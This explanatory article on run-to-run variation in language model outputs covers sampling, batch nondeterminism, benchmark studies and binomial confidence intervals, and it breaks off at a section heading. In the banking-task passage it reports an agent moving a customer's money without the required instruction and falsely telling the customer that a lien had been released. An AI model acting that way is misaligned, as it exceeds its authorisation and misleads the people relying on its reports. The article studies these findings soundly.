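# How reliable is a single run of a large language model? Variation between repeated runs on the same task and what it means for unsupervised use

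## Why can the same model answer the same question rightly once and wrongly the next time?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents, systems in which a model works through many steps and uses tools such as code, files or a browser. The same model, given the same request twice, often gives two different responses. Usually only the wording differs, but sometimes one response is right and the other wrong. When that happens, the user can infer little about the next response from a single trial.

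Two attempts at the same programming task show how this can happen. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeatedly gave Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from 2025, a task from Django, an open-source framework for building websites. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages created by Paginator, a Django component that splits a long list into pages. The model's settings should in theory have produced the same result each time. In the two attempts, its written reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At the 94th, one attempt continued with a plan to search for Paginator and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. In the first attempt, the model then searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the model inserted the new code in the wrong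 place and broke the program. In the second, the model searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, and solved the problem.

### How a model produces text

Before each new token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, then

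p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer-service agent has four possible next steps, each treated as one token for simplicity, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next step | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
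|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Sampling picks at random, with more probable options picked more often. At temperature 1, the most likely step comes up about 64% of the time, and two independent attempts take different steps about 53% of the time (one minus the sum of the squared probabilities). At temperature 0.5, two attempts differ about 24% of the time. At temperature 0, the temperature formula would require dividing by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead, which is called greedy decoding.

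The most direct source of variation is the random draw that picks each token. An ordinary algorithm generates the random numbers, and starting it from the same number, called the seed, reproduces the same draws. If everything else also stays fixed, the model produces the same text.

A single different token matters because it becomes part of the input for every token after it. In a chat, the result may be a different phrase or a different method of solving an equation. In an agent, a different token can mean a different search, which returns different information and leads to a different next step. Runs also tend to diverge early. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts by DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming. At temperature 1, the median pair first differed at the fifth token, so nearly all of the work came after the split.

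### Same text, same answer, correct answer

A task is one problem with a fixed prompt and a fixed way of deciding whether the result is correct. A run is one independent attempt at a task, with no memory of earlier attempts. The success probability, p, is the unknown chance that a new run of a given model on a given task succeeds. The success rate is the share of observed runs that succeeded, and it is an estimate of p. For example, seven successes in ten runs give a success rate of 0.7. A mixed-outcome task is one on which the same model succeeds in some runs and fails in others, as Qwen3-32B did on the Django problem.

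Two runs can agree in their text, in their answer, or in being correct. Two solutions to an equation may have no sentence in common and still both end in x = 4, or they may both end in x = 5 when the answer is 4. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash one's car. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, gave that answer in some runs and recommended walking in others. Of the 53 models, five were reliably right, 15 were right some of the time, and 33 gave the same wrong answer every time.

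In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success. Their score for outcome consistency on one task is (2r − 1)², where r is the success rate. It equals 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Another score measures whether the runs took similar steps, since an agent can reach the same result by different routes.

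### Why temperature zero is not enough

Users of reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, often cannot set the temperature to zero to try to get repeatable results, because the provider fixes it. The most likely reason is that some of these models perform worse without sampling, though this is inferred from test results and is not the providers' own explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% on average at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at zero. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) can also become repetitive, as Hydari and Iqbal note, which is a particular problem when the reasoning is long. Not every model performs worse at zero. Devstral-2, a larger programming model from the French company Mistral, solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, a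 difference well within random variation.

Even where users can set the temperature to zero, results still vary because of how computers do arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

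A language model performs a vast number of such additions for every token. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains why their order changes from run to run. A server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes as requests arrive and finish. Routines on the graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, using the split that is fastest for the current batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce very slightly different token scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, the difference can change which one ranks first, and the two runs then diverge.

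The best-known account of this effect is a Thinking Machines Lab blog post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He et al., 2025). It attributes the effect primarily to varying server load, which changes the batch size, the number of requests processed together (quoted in Willison, 2025). The routines can be perfectly repeatable for a batch of fixed size, but users can't control who else is using the server. Before the post, a common explanation was rounding errors combined with the unpredictable timing of parallel processors.

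To measure how far such differences spread, Gond and colleagues sent 350 chat requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, first one at a time and then under normal batching, and compared the first 512 tokens of each response. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some responses matched for all 512. After the first difference, the next stretch of matching text was close to zero tokens long for most requests. The programming agents diverged much sooner at temperature zero, at a median of 56 tokens for DeepSWE-preview and 32 for Qwen3-32B, so how long two greedy runs stay identical depends on the model and the kind of work.

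Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that each request goes through its additions in one fixed order, whatever the size of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted this method. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs under normal operation and only one with the new routines. The original version of these routines slowed the system by 61.5%. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, but still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM, another such program, also offers the method, but its *Batch Invariance* documentation says the operator has to turn it on.

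Other engineers have since looked for faster or more complete solutions. Gond and colleagues let the server produce tokens at full speed, recheck them in a fixed order, and return to the last matching token if the check finds a difference. This slows only the requests that need repeatability. Other work addresses sources of variation besides batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* deals with differences that arise when operators split a model over a different number of GPUs. *Vosti* (2026) adds the scheduler and the memory that stores earlier calculations, because repeatable arithmetic can still give different results if the rest of the system supplies different inputs. Even a system that controls all of these sources can give the same wrong answer on every run.

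In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (October 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues directly tested how often these numerical differences decide whether an answer is correct. They took 902 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics word problems, in 6,596 different wordings, and ran them twice with identical greedy settings. They tested four models, counting Qwen-3 8B with and without its reasoning mode as two.

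| Model | Reworded questions whose outcome flipped | Original questions whose outcome flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B, reasoning mode | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.2% | 1.0% |

About as many answers flipped from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so overall accuracy showed no systematic shift. The flip rate of one or two in a hundred was measured on short, easy questions. The median model in the wider study answered 94% of the originals correctly, and a question that a model almost always gets right can seldom flip. The variation can be much larger with sampling switched on or on harder tasks.

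### Tools, updates and graders

An agent's result also depends on what its tools return. A web page may have changed since the last run, a database may hold a new entry, or a service may take too long to respond. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed cannot prevent this. Testers can deal with it by recording and replaying the tools' responses. Memory and retrieved documents can vary in the same way. If a system adds notes from an earlier conversation to the prompt without telling the user, the task has changed even though the user typed the same words.

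The model may also change, because a provider can update it or the software around it without changing the name that users see. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions a technique that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise version. The software version matters too. Faghih and colleagues left a fifth model, LLaMA-3.1 8B, out of their GSM8K rerun because its original answers came from a different version of the software that ran it. Since p is specific to a given model, a success rate measured last spring may not apply to the system now offered under the same name.

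Finally, the grader's verdict can vary even when the answer stays the same. This matters little when a program compares a number with the known solution. It matters more for essays, explanations and other open-ended answers, which researchers often grade with a second language model that is subject to all the sources of variation described above. If the model's true success rate is p and the grader gives the wrong verdict at random in a share e of cases, the expected measured success rate is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With e at 5%, a task that the model always solves shows an expected success rate of 95% and looks like a mixed-outcome task. Faghih and colleagues guarded against this by using several judge models for open-ended questions and keeping only the wordings on which the judges agreed. This precaution does not measure how often a single judge reverses its own verdict.

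### Rerunning is not rephrasing

People seldom ask for the same thing in exactly the same words, and rewording a question can itself change whether the model answers correctly. In a smaller experiment, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and ran each wording five times at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, correctness differed more often between two wordings than between two runs of the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it differed 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time between runs of the same wording.

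Rabanser and colleagues likewise score sensitivity to rephrasing separately from consistency between runs. The definitions above make the same distinction by treating a reworded prompt as a new task with its own p. Success rates from reruns apply to the exact wording tested, and someone who rewords the request each time should expect less consistent results than those rates suggest.

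## How much do results on one task change from run to run?

Scrum is a widely used method of organising software teams, with certification tests made up of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions. Each model answered the full set five times with each of three prompt styles. Scores barely changed between runs. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, and the models kept the same ranking throughout.

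A model's test score can stay the same from run to run even when its answers to individual questions change, because a question that changes from right to wrong cancels out another that changes from wrong to right.

### Why totals are steadier than tasks

In one run, a task adds 1 to the total if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If its success probability is p, the variance of that contribution (the average squared distance from its mean) is p(1 − p). The variances of independent tasks add up, so the standard deviation of the total, roughly its typical distance from the average, is

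SD = √(Σ p_i(1 − p_i))

A task that always succeeds or always fails adds nothing to this sum. A task with p = 0.5 adds 0.25, the most that any task can add.

Suppose a set contains 200 tasks. The model always solves 100 of them, never solves 60, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 40. On average it solves 120, or 60%. The variance is 40 × 0.25 = 10, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 tasks, or 1.6 percentage points, and about 96% of runs score between 57% and 63%. But someone who needs one of those 40 tasks done still has only a 50% chance of success on a given run. Between two runs, 20 of the 40 change outcome on average, although the totals typically differ by only three or four tasks.

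With a larger set of tasks, the overall percentage score varies less from run to run, but the result on any single task is no more predictable. If a model has an independent 50% chance of passing each of 400 tasks in a set of 2,000, and its results on the rest never change, the standard deviation of the total is ten tasks, or only half a percentage point.

The same formula, in which two runs disagree on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), gives a rough estimate of how many answers could have changed between Scrum runs. Scores varied most for GPT-5 mini with a prompt that asked it to justify answers from the official Scrum Guide, where the standard deviation was 0.58 points, or 5.8 questions. If the questions varied independently, two of these runs would disagree on about 67 questions (twice the variance of the total), although the highest and lowest totals were only 16 questions apart. Scores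 varied least for Gemini 3 Flash with a plain prompt, where two runs would disagree on about two questions. These estimates indicate little more than an order of magnitude, because five runs give only a crude estimate of a standard deviation.

### Five hundred programming tasks, ten runs each

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using two agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. A developer who compares two systems on one run each could easily mistake a lucky run for an improvement of two or three points.

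Results on individual tasks varied far more. DeepSWE-preview, run in a framework called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. In a typical group of five runs, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% every time (pass^5). It therefore solved 37.4% of the tasks, or about 187, in some of the five runs but not all.

These figures also provide a check on the formula. The five runs of a mixed task split four to one or three to two, so two of them picked at random disagree 40% or 60% of the time. Across the whole set, that means two runs disagree on 75 to 112 tasks on average. The formula then predicts a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points for the total, and the measured value was 1.5. The total can therefore be steady even though results on individual tasks vary.

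Two runs always diverged within the first 1% of the text. Setting the temperature to zero delayed this slightly but did not make the scores steadier. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler of the two frameworks, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 points at temperature zero.

### Half the tasks mixed

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) report a smaller experiment with results for every task. Their test of coding assistants has 16 scenarios based on programmers' everyday work. Each scenario has a neutral and a bad-tempered user, both played by a second language model, which makes 32 tasks. To see how much results varied, they ran GLM-5.1, an openly available model of middling strength, five times on each task and used automatic checks, such as software tests, to decide whether it had succeeded.

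| Successful runs out of five | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Half the tasks had mixed outcomes across runs, and two runs disagreed on about eight of the 32 tasks on average. Yet the overall quality score varied little, averaging 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. One reason is that the score is the average of six measures, and only one of them is the share of tasks that passed the checks, so a six-point rise in that share alone raises the score by one point. Even so, Podivilov and colleagues traced 60.5% of the score's variance to the share of tasks passed.

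The researchers describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable tasks. That is a reasonable description for the overall score, but 16 of the 32 tasks is a lot for a programmer who doesn't know whether their own task is unstable. The researchers chose GLM-5.1 because they expected it to be inconsistent enough to reveal variation, so the proportion may not hold for other models. Some of the variation may come from the simulated user, who can respond differently each time.

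### Banking tasks with current models

More recent models show the same pattern. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four of them on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight runs per task. In 25 of the tasks, the agent received one assignment and worked alone. In the other 25, it also dealt with a simulated colleague who supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions. A run counted as a success only if it met every requirement.

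| Setting and model | Success rate | Tasks solved in all 8 runs | Tasks solved in 1–7 runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| Alone: Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| Alone: Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 | 19 | 5 |
| Alone: GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| With colleague: Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| With colleague: Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 2 | 16 | 7 |
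| With colleague: Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 0 | 22 | 3 |
| With colleague: GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 5 | 9 | 11 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar success rates on the 25 tasks they did alone, 38.5% and 42%. Opus succeeded in all eight runs on six of those tasks, and this suggests that a bank could have relied on it for them. Gemini did not succeed in all eight runs on any task. Its 77 successes all came from 19 mixed tasks, where some runs succeeded and others failed, and its success rate over the 152 runs of those tasks was about 51%. On the tasks with a colleague, the success rates of Opus and Sol differed by only 1.5 points, but Opus had 16 mixed tasks and Sol had nine.

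Some of these tasks could look mixed because the grader varied. A language model assessed some of the requirements, alongside automatic checks of what the agent had done. Rupawalla had a second model grade the same saved runs, and the two agreed on whether the whole task had succeeded in 97.8% of runs in one setting and 98.6% in the other. Even if every disagreement were a random mistake by the main grader, such mistakes would make only about three or four of 25 perfectly steady tasks look mixed over eight runs, compared with the nine to 22 observed.

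*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removes this doubt, because a program checks the rules of a computer game at every step and always gives the same verdict on the same code. In three runs on its 72 tasks, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 45 at least once but only 20 every time. The number solved per run had a standard deviation of about three tasks.

### What one recorded success is worth

Published scores often rest on one run per task, which cannot show whether a success would happen again. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports five complete runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 in all five runs.

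The 12 mixed tasks passed in about 40% of their runs, which accounts for roughly 24 of the model's 84 passes. The other 60 came from the 12 steady tasks, which passed all five times. A pass picked at random therefore has about a 70% chance of coming from a steady task.

Agents' Last Exam also gives partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sorts the results into passes, partial passes and failures. Sonnet's results changed category between runs on 22 of the 87 tasks. Most of the others had nearly constant scores, and the median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 across its runs. On the tasks that changed category, the standard deviation was 0.35, much too large for scores that varied only slightly around a pass mark.

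Each task had an original recorded result and five repeats. Among the tasks whose repeats changed category, those that originally passed scored 0.31 lower on average when repeated, while those that originally failed scored 0.48 higher. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because if a task succeeds half the time and the recorded run happens to be a success, later runs can only match that result or fall below it. The two effects offset each other, so the average over all tasks moved by no more than 0.03 for any of the five models in the main comparison.

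Newer models also vary from run to run on a different set of tasks. Sediqin and colleagues examined five runs per task by five agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Claude Fable 5.1 was recorded as passing 43 tasks, but it failed 21 of them in at least one of the five runs.

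### An early measurement with 100 runs per question

With five or eight runs, a task that succeeds 95% of the time will usually show no failures. In a larger experiment at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each of 198 questions 100 times at temperature zero. Both models date from 2024 and lack the long written reasoning of later models, so the results do not describe how current models perform.

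The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field answer about 65% of them correctly, and skilled non-experts with web access about 34%. Meincke and colleagues asked each model every question 100 times and set three pass marks for a question: at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 answers correct. They compared the share of questions passed with 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options.

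| Correct runs required out of 100 | GPT-4o's lead over guessing, in points | 95% confidence interval | GPT-4o-mini's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 21.7 | 12.1 to 30.8 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 11.1 | 2.0 to 19.7 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 5.1 | −3.5 to 13.1 | 4.5 |

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value 95% of the time. At the highest mark, GPT-4o's interval includes zero, so it may have done no better than guessing. GPT-4o passed about 47% of questions at the lowest mark, 36% at the middle one and 30% at the highest. On roughly one question in six, it was right most of the time but not every time.

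Meincke and colleagues used the same 25% guessing baseline at every pass mark. That figure fits someone who guesses once and repeats the answer 100 times. The comparison makes some sense for a model at temperature zero, which may well choose the same option every time without any good reason for it. But someone who guessed afresh each time would have less than a one in a million chance of getting the same question right 51 times out of 100, let alone 100 times, so even the strictest result is far above that kind of chance. The shrinking lead over the baseline as the pass mark rises is therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of a lack of knowledge.

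The wording of the prompt also changed results on individual questions. Meincke and colleagues compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". For GPT-4o, the polite version raised the success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another, but the two versions did not differ significantly over the whole test. Removing an instruction about the format of the answer had a clearer effect, mainly on consistency. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 points, while the share it answered correctly at least 51 times hardly changed.

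### Which tasks tend to be mixed?

A model's results on a task vary from run to run when the task is near the limit of its ability, so the same task can give consistent results for one model and mixed results for another. In one Bank-World task, the agent had to divide a business's assets among three partners. Opus and Sol succeeded in all eight runs, Gemini failed in all eight, and Grok succeeded in one. Only Grok's results varied, although Gemini was the worse choice for the task.

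Tasks with several requirements are especially likely to succeed in some runs and fail in others if one failure spoils the whole result. A model that meets each of five independent requirements 90% of the time meets all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In a Bank-World task about the sale of a truck, the agent had to repay the customer's loan, divide the remaining money, arrange the transfer of the ownership document and report accurately on its progress. Opus divided the money correctly in all eight runs, but described the status of the document correctly in only four and completed the whole task in two.

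*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also connects unreliable repairs with interacting requirements. Agents had to fix software while checking its behaviour on screen, and fixing one fault could leave a connected one elsewhere. Of 29 computer-game tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved three on its first run but only one in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 on its first run and ten in all three, so interacting requirements do not make every model inconsistent.

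Outcomes can also differ between runs when the instructions leave a decision open. In the truck task, $10,105.91 remained after the agent had paid off the loan and some interest. The customer wanted to keep part of it for wages and put the rest towards a credit line, but had not said how much to keep. In one run, Grok asked, waited for the answer of $6,000, and divided the money accordingly. In another, it noted that it had no figure, put the entire sum into the customer's current account and offered to change this later. Grok calculated the available money correctly in both runs, but in the second it broke the requirement to get the customer's instruction before moving the money. It also told the customer in that run that the bank had released its claim on the truck, when Grok had only requested the release.

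On other tasks, models make the same mistake nearly every time. One Scrum question asked whether the Product Backlog (the team's list of future work) "might commit to a Product Goal". The expected answer was false, because Scrum makes the commitment compulsory. All three models answered true with all three styles of prompt. Vilar and colleagues suggest that the strong association between "Product Backlog" and "Product Goal" outweighed the word "might". In the Bank-World task with three partners, the 15 failed runs by Gemini and Grok all made identical payments, consistent with leaving out a debt of $275. Repeated runs tend to reproduce a mistaken line of reasoning when it is much more probable than the alternatives.

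These explanations come from records of what the models did, which can show where two runs diverged but not what inside the model made the two choices nearly equal. Rupawalla notes the same limit for the banking results. The studies also identified their mixed tasks by repeating them, and even this can give an unstable answer. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five more times on 50 of the 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, with the same settings. In the first set of runs, 25% of the 87 tasks had changed category. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 would have changed category in the new runs, but 23 did.

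## How is the success probability of a single task estimated?

Five runs can leave it unclear whether a task is mixed at all, and they give an even rougher idea of how often the model would succeed on it. To work out how rough, statisticians treat the runs like tosses of a weighted coin. Each of n runs succeeds with the same unknown probability p, regardless of how the others turned out. The chance of exactly c successes is then

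P(c) = n! / (c! (n − c)!) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Five runs give exactly four successes 41% of the time if p is 0.8 and 16% of the time if p is 0.5. Four successes out of five are therefore consistent with both a fairly reliable model and one that fails half the time.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply the same model to agents. They treat p as fixed, so that only the outcomes of the runs are random. The success rate, c/n, is right on average, however few the runs, but any one estimate may be far off. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and p, is

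SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Since p is unknown, testers use the observed success rate, c/n, in its place. Four successes in five runs give a rate of 80% with a standard error of 18 percentage points, while 80 successes in 100 runs give the same rate with a standard error of four points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. If p is near 0.5, a tester needs about 96 runs to estimate it to within ten points with 95% confidence, and about 385 to estimate it to within five.

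### Intervals for a handful of runs

The textbook confidence interval is c/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For 80 successes in 100 runs, this gives a sensible interval of 72% to 88%. For 4 successes in 5 runs, it gives 45% to 115%, although no probability can exceed 100%. For 5 successes in 5 runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to 100% alone. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, this does not establish that p is exactly 1.

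Five runs can produce only six possible success rates, and the results cluster at one end when p is near 0 or 1, so a smooth, symmetrical normal curve fits them poorly. The formula also calculates its margin of error from the observed rate, so a lucky streak makes the estimate look both better and more certain.

The Wilson interval, dating from 1927, tests every possible value of p using the standard error that belongs to that value. It keeps each p for which c/n lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With r = c/n and z = 1.96, the limits are

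[r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For four successes in five, the middle of the interval is 67% and the margin is 29 points, which gives 38% to 96%.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. It excludes a value of p only if, under that value, the probability of at least as many successes as observed, or of at most as many, is below 2.5%. After five successes in five runs, the lower limit solves p⁵ = 0.025, so p could be as low as 48%, and the model could still fail more than half the time.

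| Successes | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% | 28% to 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

For a task with p = 0.9 and five runs, the textbook 95% interval contains p in only 40% of experiments, mainly because all five runs succeed 59% of the time and the interval then shrinks to the single point 1. The Wilson interval contains p in 92% of experiments and the exact interval in 99%.

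The textbook interval does not reliably become more accurate as runs are added. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the success probability p is 0.5, the interval contains the true value 95.1% of the time with 17 runs but only 91.9% with 40. For p = 0.005, it does so 94.5% of the time with 591 runs but only 79.2% with 592. These jumps occur because the number of successes must be a whole number. By symmetry, the same drop occurs for a model that fails on average once in 200 runs.

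Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one for 40 runs or fewer. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated language model tests with 3 to 100 questions. The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one task if the runs are independent and each either succeeds or fails. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide for general use, but it is still a good choice for showing that p exceeds some minimum, because its coverage never falls below the stated level.

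### How many faultless runs are enough?

Suppose a user needs p to be at least 95%, perhaps because nobody will check the results. If p were exactly 95%, n runs would all succeed with probability 0.95^n, and if p were lower, this would be even less likely. The tester chooses n so that the probability is at most 5%:

0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

Showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 95% therefore requires 59 runs without a failure, and showing that it is at least 99% requires 299. Dividing three by the tolerable failure rate gives a good approximation, in these cases 60 and 300 runs. The figures of 59 and 299 come from a one-sided test, which assigns the whole 5% risk of error to overestimating p. The two-sided exact interval allows only a 2.5% risk of overestimating p, so it requires 72 and 368 runs.

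If the test allows one failure, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

p^n + n × p^(n − 1) × (1 − p) ≤ 0.05

| Minimum p to show | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

One failure in 59 runs lowers the minimum that the test can show from 95% to about 92%.

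The tester has to fix the number of runs and the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose the tester plans 59 runs, sees one failure, and adds 34 more to reach the 93 in the table. A model with p of exactly 95% then has two chances to pass, and does so 7.5% of the time instead of at most 5%. That chance grows further if the tester keeps adding runs until the model passes.

Even a model with p = 0.99 completes 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time, so one failure in 59 runs is poor evidence that p is below 95%.

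### Failures that three runs miss

Tests of language models often use far fewer than 59 runs per task. If a task's failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − f)^n.

| True failure rate | No failure in 3 runs | In 20 runs | In 50 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 86% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 51% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

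In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) looked for such hidden failures by giving about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection of safety tests, to GPT-4o and three smaller open models. A failure was usually a harmful response or a missing refusal rather than a wrong answer. With three runs per prompt at temperature zero, 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure. The average failure rate was 14.4%. If every combination had failed at that rate, only about 63% would have shown no failure, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts.

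Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Prompts that had looked safe in three runs often failed in some of these runs, although the study does not quantify this. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled only after about 20 to 50 runs. The failure rates of models with similar scores in the short test differed by up to a factor of two.

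Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically underestimate the risk of failure. They do underestimate the number of prompts on which a model can fail, but not the average failure rate, because c/n is right on average even with three runs. For a prompt on which the model rarely fails, three runs usually show a failure rate of zero and occasionally one of 33% or more. The models in the experiment were older or small, so their failure rates do not describe current systems, but the probabilities in the table hold for any model.

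### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statistics describes what is known about p as a probability distribution and updates it after each run. The usual starting point, or prior, is a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, work like a successes and b failures counted in advance. After c successes in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(a + c, b + n − c), and its mean is

(a + c) / (a + b + n)

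Bowyer and colleagues recommend a = b = 1, which makes every value of p equally likely before any runs. Four successes in five runs then give a mean of 71% and a 95% credible interval of 36% to 96%, close to the Wilson interval. If the prior is reasonable, p lies within this credible interval with 95% probability. Five successes in five runs give a mean of 86%, a more cautious estimate than the raw 100%.

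The updated distribution also gives the chance that the model will keep succeeding. Software engineers define reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a stated period. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to future tasks given to a language model. For a single task with a = b = 1 and n faultless runs so far, the probability that the next m runs all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that a perfect record is followed by another of the same length is therefore only about even, at 55% for five runs and 50% for 59.

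With few runs, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a tester gives the prior the weight of five runs and then sees five successes in five runs. A prior mean of 50% gives a new estimate of 75%, and a prior mean of 90% gives 95%. To account for this, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a set of plausible priors and report the range of results. If a decision depends on which of the priors is right, the tester needs more runs.

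### Borrowing from other tasks

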